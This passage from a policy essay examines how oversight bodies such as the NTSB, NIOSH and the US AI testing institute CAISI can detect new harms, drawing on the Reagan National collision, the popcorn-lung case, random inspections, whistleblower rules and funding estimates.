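The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the TWA crash, examines accidents but does not regulate anyone. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress made it fully separate, because an investigation may find the department's own rules or inspectors at fault. The board can demand evidence, and the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its findings.

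The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes, but recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed, according to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. This is a good record for a body without enforcement powers. However, the figure excludes open recommendations, and some recipients may have planned the changes anyway.

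The board's investigation of a collision in Washington shows what separate investigators can add. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was on a published route that passed under the approach to a runway. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) explains that a helicopter flying at the route's maximum height along the river's eastern shore would have had only about 75 feet between it and a landing airplane, and even less farther out over the river.

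The FAA had ample evidence of the danger. The NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial airplanes at Reagan National Airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about one for every 62 commercial operations (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. But the FAA reviewed near-collisions case by case, according to Gizmodo. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says the FAA also did not act on local controllers' concerns and recommendations. According to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the board heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad.

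Reporting had produced thousands of records, but nobody at the FAA put them together. The NTSB did so within six weeks of the crash and called the risk intolerable. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts. The board's staff weren't responsible for the route, which probably made the pattern easier for them to accept. But they looked for it only after 67 people had died, even though the board is also allowed to study hazards before an accident.

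No country has an equivalent of the NTSB for AI. METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate, whereas NTSB investigators would not have. Such a board would suit sudden events like the break-ins of 2026, but it would be much less useful for gradual harms, because an investigation has to start from an event. Its independence would also have limits, as the NTSB's does. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

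### The lung disease at a popcorn plant

Workers who suspect that their jobs are making them ill can ask for an investigation before anyone has identified a cause. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, carries out "health hazard evaluations" when employers, unions or groups of employees request them. A request usually needs only three employees, and they can ask NIOSH not to tell the employer their names. Its investigators can enter the workplace, sample the air and offer workers medical tests, but they cannot fine the employer.

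An OSHA inspector mainly checks whether an employer has broken a rule. When no rule exists yet, it is more useful to ask what is making people ill, as NIOSH does.

In May 2000 a doctor told Missouri's health department about eight former workers at a microwave-popcorn plant who seemed to have bronchiolitis obliterans, a rare disease that permanently blocks the small airways of the lungs. The state asked NIOSH for help. That November its investigators tested 117 of the plant's 135 workers and found obstructed airways at 3.3 times the expected rate, and at 10.8 times the expected rate among those who had never smoked. Workers with more exposure to diacetyl, a chemical in the butter flavoring, had worse lungs. OSHA had no exposure limit for diacetyl, so the plant could have passed an ordinary inspection of its air.

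The case is strong evidence for open-ended investigation but weaker evidence for letting workers request it, because the request came from a state agency after a doctor had noticed the pattern. Earlier, in the mid-1980s, NIOSH had investigated two young workers with similar lung disease at an Indiana company that made mixes for bakeries. It could not identify the cause, perhaps because two cases at a small company were too few. Even after the Missouri investigation, OSHA did not set a limit for diacetyl.

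In April 2025 the government laid off roughly 90% of NIOSH's staff, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* The layoffs upended the agency's health hazard evaluations, CBS News reported. A lawsuit preserved many of the jobs, but those employees remained on paid leave instead of returning to work. The government reversed the cuts in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026), and Congress gave the agency $366.8 million for the fiscal year.

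According to ISHN, more than 600 NIOSH employees got their jobs back, but 233, about 22% of the staff, had left over the previous year. LHSFNA's *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency’s Future* adds that major research projects will be hard to resume. In the summer of 2025, a doctor with eight sick patients from one factory would have had trouble finding anyone at NIOSH to investigate.

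### Leaving some inspections to chance

An agency can also look for hazards that no doctor or worker has noticed, provided it does not send every inspector to a place with a known problem. Suppose it makes 1,000 inspections a year, all in industries it already considers dangerous. A new hazard appears in 100 of the 10,000 workplaces outside those industries. The inspectors have no chance of finding it. If the agency instead chooses 100 of its inspections at random from the 10,000 workplaces, each random visit has a 1% chance of reaching an affected one:

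**chance of reaching at least one = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

An inspector who reaches the workplace also has to recognize the problem. If inspectors recognize it on one visit in five, the chance of discovery falls to about 18% a year. Inspectors on random visits should therefore have time to ask what has changed and whether anyone has been ill, as well as to go through the usual checklist.

The lottery study of OSHA's inspections estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries. At that rate, replacing 100 of those inspections with random visits could mean up to 240 more serious injuries, if the random visits prevented none. Reserving 5% or 10% of inspections for random visits therefore seems easier to justify than reserving 50%.

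Random visits are also a poor way to find rare hazards. If the new hazard existed in only ten of the 10,000 workplaces, 100 visits would have less than a 10% chance of reaching one. Few factories made microwave popcorn, so a doctor's report was a much better way to discover the lung disease than random inspection would have been.

Random samples also let an agency check whether it is right about where the dangers are. The US Internal Revenue Service has audited random samples of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to update the formula that selects other returns for audit. In 1995 it canceled a planned round after its budget shrank and critics objected to putting honest taxpayers through long audits. Its formula relied on returns from 1988 until it resumed random audits several years later. The newer audits are less intrusive, which seems a better answer to the critics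 than having no random audits.

### Employees who know first

Company employees often know of a harm long before an inspector could find it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The size of the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although health care also differs from other industries in other ways.

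After the Madoff scandal, Congress let the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Such rewards work only when someone has broken a law that carries a penalty. An employee at the popcorn plant who realized that butter flavoring was destroying people's lungs could not have shown that the plant violated an exposure limit, and so would have had little basis for claiming a reward.

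Protection from retaliation has a similar gap if it covers only reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger from AI even if no one has broken a law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. An engineer on another team who noticed that a chatbot was encouraging delusions would have to rely on more general laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would cover more employees and more kinds of danger.

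Legal protection can still fail if staff don't trust it or see no reason to speak. At Boeing, none of the four company representatives who knew of the test pilot's slow response to MCAS told the FAA. The controllers in Washington who feared retaliation worked for the FAA, so an agency's own staff also need a safe way to report.

### Writing the duty into law

Agency leaders can end most of these arrangements with a memo unless a statute requires them. Lee criticized agencies for neglecting duties outside their core mission and suggested several ways Congress could make them perform those duties.

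A deadline set by Congress helps an oversight body stay able to notice new harms, because courts will often enforce it, though they rarely review an agency's failure to act. A 1996 law gave the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, a deadline for rules on harmful radiation from transmitters. The Commission lacked health expertise, so it borrowed data and advice from the EPA and the FDA. Its rules ended up closer to those agencies' views than one might expect from a regulator friendly to industry. Lee acknowledges that an agency that borrows expertise loses some control over its own decisions.

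Congress can also give another agency the right to interfere. For years the commission that licenses hydroelectric dams neglected its environmental duties. After Congress required it to consult the EPA, its performance measurably improved. But the two agencies then have to spend time negotiating.

Publishing a measure of performance can motivate an agency too. In the 2000s the SEC began enforcing a law against bribing foreign officials much more eagerly, possibly because it could advertise the number of cases and the size of the fines. But publishing case counts could easily make an agency worse at noticing new harms, because it can raise the count fastest by pursuing violations it already understands. A better measure would be how much staff examined, such as the number of random visits they made or unsorted complaints they read.

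Finally, Congress can make the office responsible for a neglected duty independent of the rest of the agency. It did this most fully with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is formally part of the Federal Reserve but takes no orders from it. Lee wrote in 2016 that consumer credit had become far less likely to be inadequately regulated. But this independence did not protect the Bureau in 2025, when its own head ordered the staff to stop work.

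Somebody also has to check that the agency performs its written duties. An FAA order required yearly reviews of helicopter routes, and the NTSB concluded that these would have been a chance to identify the danger in Washington. The FAA could not produce a record of any review of the Washington chart. If a statute had required the FAA to publish each review by a fixed date, a missing one would have been obvious, and someone might have been able to sue.

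### Protecting the staff and the money

*Structural Deregulation* focuses on presidents who remove an agency's means of performing its duties, more than on the duties themselves. It concludes that existing law offers little protection. The main statute on agency procedure exempts management and personnel, and presidents can work around the laws on withheld funds and vacant posts. The paper therefore proposes remedies through Congress, which could write safeguards into statutes in advance or use its oversight powers afterwards. Freeman and Jacobs concede that all these remedies face serious political hurdles and have significant downsides. Suppose a law required an agency to employ 500 bank examiners. It would stop a president from cutting them to 50, but it might also stop the agency from replacing some of them with software specialists.

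Stable funding has proved hard to guarantee. Congress financed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on yearly budget votes, but in July 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the Bureau could draw. This kind of funding makes cuts less frequent because legislators have to change a law to make them, but it can't prevent cuts altogether.

Pay is easier to fix. After the savings-and-loan crisis, Congress let the federal bank regulators set salaries outside the normal government scale. Bodies that oversee AI face a wider pay gap. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the salary cap for most federal employees at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. The think tank, closely aligned with President Trump, proposes letting agencies hire up to 20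 AI experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules. It also supports the U.S. Tech Force, a federal program that brings in specialists for one or two years. Short terms make it easier to recruit people from industry, but an investigator who leaves after eighteen months takes with her much of the judgment she has just developed at the agency.

### Handing over a subject

Sometimes an agency has good reasons to give up a subject, as the FAA did when it passed near-miss reports to NASA. That transfer worked because NASA agreed to do the job, received money for it and was better placed to win pilots' trust. By contrast, the FTC did not examine the mortgage lenders that the Federal Reserve left to it, and when Britain's AISI stopped testing new models for bias, no other body took over.

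A legislature could require any agency that wants to drop a subject to first name another body to take it over. The new body would have to confirm in public that it has the power, staff and money to do the work, and the agency would have to hand over its old files. Until then, the agency would keep opening cases on the subject. An agency could still narrow its mandate, but it would be harder to leave a subject with no one responsible for it. The rule could fail if a minister told another department to accept a duty it had no intention of carrying out. A yearly count of the cases the new body opened would reveal this fairly quickly.

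### What a stronger American AI institute would cost

CAISI, the American AI testing institute, lacks most of these safeguards. No statute sets out its duties, according to the America First Policy Institute. It still depends on a temporary loan and on voluntary access to models.

IFP (the Institute for Progress), a think tank that promotes innovation, estimated what the institute would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It estimated that a "limited" version would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. It also compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies, including AISI. The table sets these estimates beside two other proposals.

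| Proposal | Yearly funds | What the institute would do |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests of new models and baseline standards, with little outside work |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Rapid tests of new models, including Chinese ones, and assessments of AI progress |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Security tests, technical help for agencies and companies, quarterly reports on foreign competition |
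| IFP, equipped version | $84 million | Everything in the AI Action Plan, with more frequent tests |

IFP's largest figure starts with four groups of specialists:

**$3.5 million + $24.6 million + $13.7 million + $10.2 million = $52 million**

The money would go, in order, to recruiting experts, developing tests and standards, running the tests while monitoring AI progress, and sharing the results. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per employee with benefits and other costs, so $52 million would pay for roughly 150 people. The America First Policy Institute puts the current staff at 20 to 30.

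IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten specialists, 10% for other overhead, and a further 10% for outside contracts and 8% for computing. At one support employee per six specialists, the total is about $79 million, reasonably close to IFP's $84 million. The flat salary is the weakest assumption. IFP admits that it understates the cost of senior technical staff, and it is less than half of what the median engineer earns at an AI company. If the institute had to pay much more to keep its best people, $84 million would pay for a smaller team.

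Both think tanks want more money for the institute, but they differ on how to protect it. IFP wants Congress to increase the budget and pass the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation that could take money from companies and charities to support NIST and its AI institute. The foundation could pay for fellowships and partnerships that the government finds hard to fund. But companies could also use it to fund the body that tests their models, so it would need strict rules on who pays for what.

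The America First Policy Institute would fix the federal institute's duties in law, while leaving room for new tasks. It would also bar "DEI-related activities" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its brief cites federal guidance on "harmful biases" as an example of what to exclude. Such a statute would protect the federal institute's work on weapons and hacking from the next administration, but it might also prevent the institute from testing whether a model marks down job applicants because of their names. A secretary can quickly reverse a narrow policy, but a narrow statute lasts until Congress undoes it, which took ten years with the derivatives law of 2000. Congress could avoid this problem by listing the subjects the institute must study without prohibiting any.

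Legislators from both parties have tried to establish the institute in statute. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but neither became law. Both bills would have relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This requirement would solve the problem of access, which more money alone cannot do. But the bill would also place the work in a different department, and unless Congress transferred the existing staff, the new program would first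 have to rebuild their expertise.

### The price of noticing more

A body that looks for more dangers will raise more false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms stop listening. Air traffic controllers have software that warns them when two aircraft may collide. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of these alerts are a nuisance. In the busy airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of them, usually because the problem had already gone away. On the night of the Washington collision, the alert sounded and the controller contacted the helicopter about six seconds later. The software presents every alert the same way, however urgent. The NTSB recommended making the most serious alerts stand out, which is a better remedy than raising the threshold for every alert.

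NASA has specialists read every report and pass on very little of what they read. This takes staff, and an agency that collects reports without hiring anyone to read them may be worse off than if it collected none, because it can later be blamed for ignoring a warning that nobody there had seen.

Duplicated work also takes up resources, but some of it is useful. If AISI and CAISI both test a model for the same weakness, one of them has arguably wasted a week, but comparing the results may reveal that one institute's test is faulty, and either institute can continue if the other loses its staff. Duplication is harder to justify when two agencies demand the same figures from a company in different formats. A shared form would remove most of that burden without reducing what officials learn.

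Firms also bear the cost of inspections that find nothing. Random visits are particularly annoying to careful employers, who have done nothing to prompt them. An oversight body can reduce this burden by reserving only a small share of its inspections for random visits and keeping those visits short. But if they are too short, inspectors will find only what was already on the checklist.

The most serious objection to a broad mandate is mission creep, in which a body keeps taking on tasks until it does none of them well. The America First Policy Institute complains that CAISI has more missions than people. But its own plan would also have CAISI help AI companies obtain government support, promote American AI exports and fight foreign regulations. Those jobs could conflict with finding faults in the same companies' products. The FAA had a similar conflict because its founding law required it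 to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote aviation in 1996. An oversight body can look for many kinds of harm without this conflict, as long as Congress gives the job of helping the industry to someone else.
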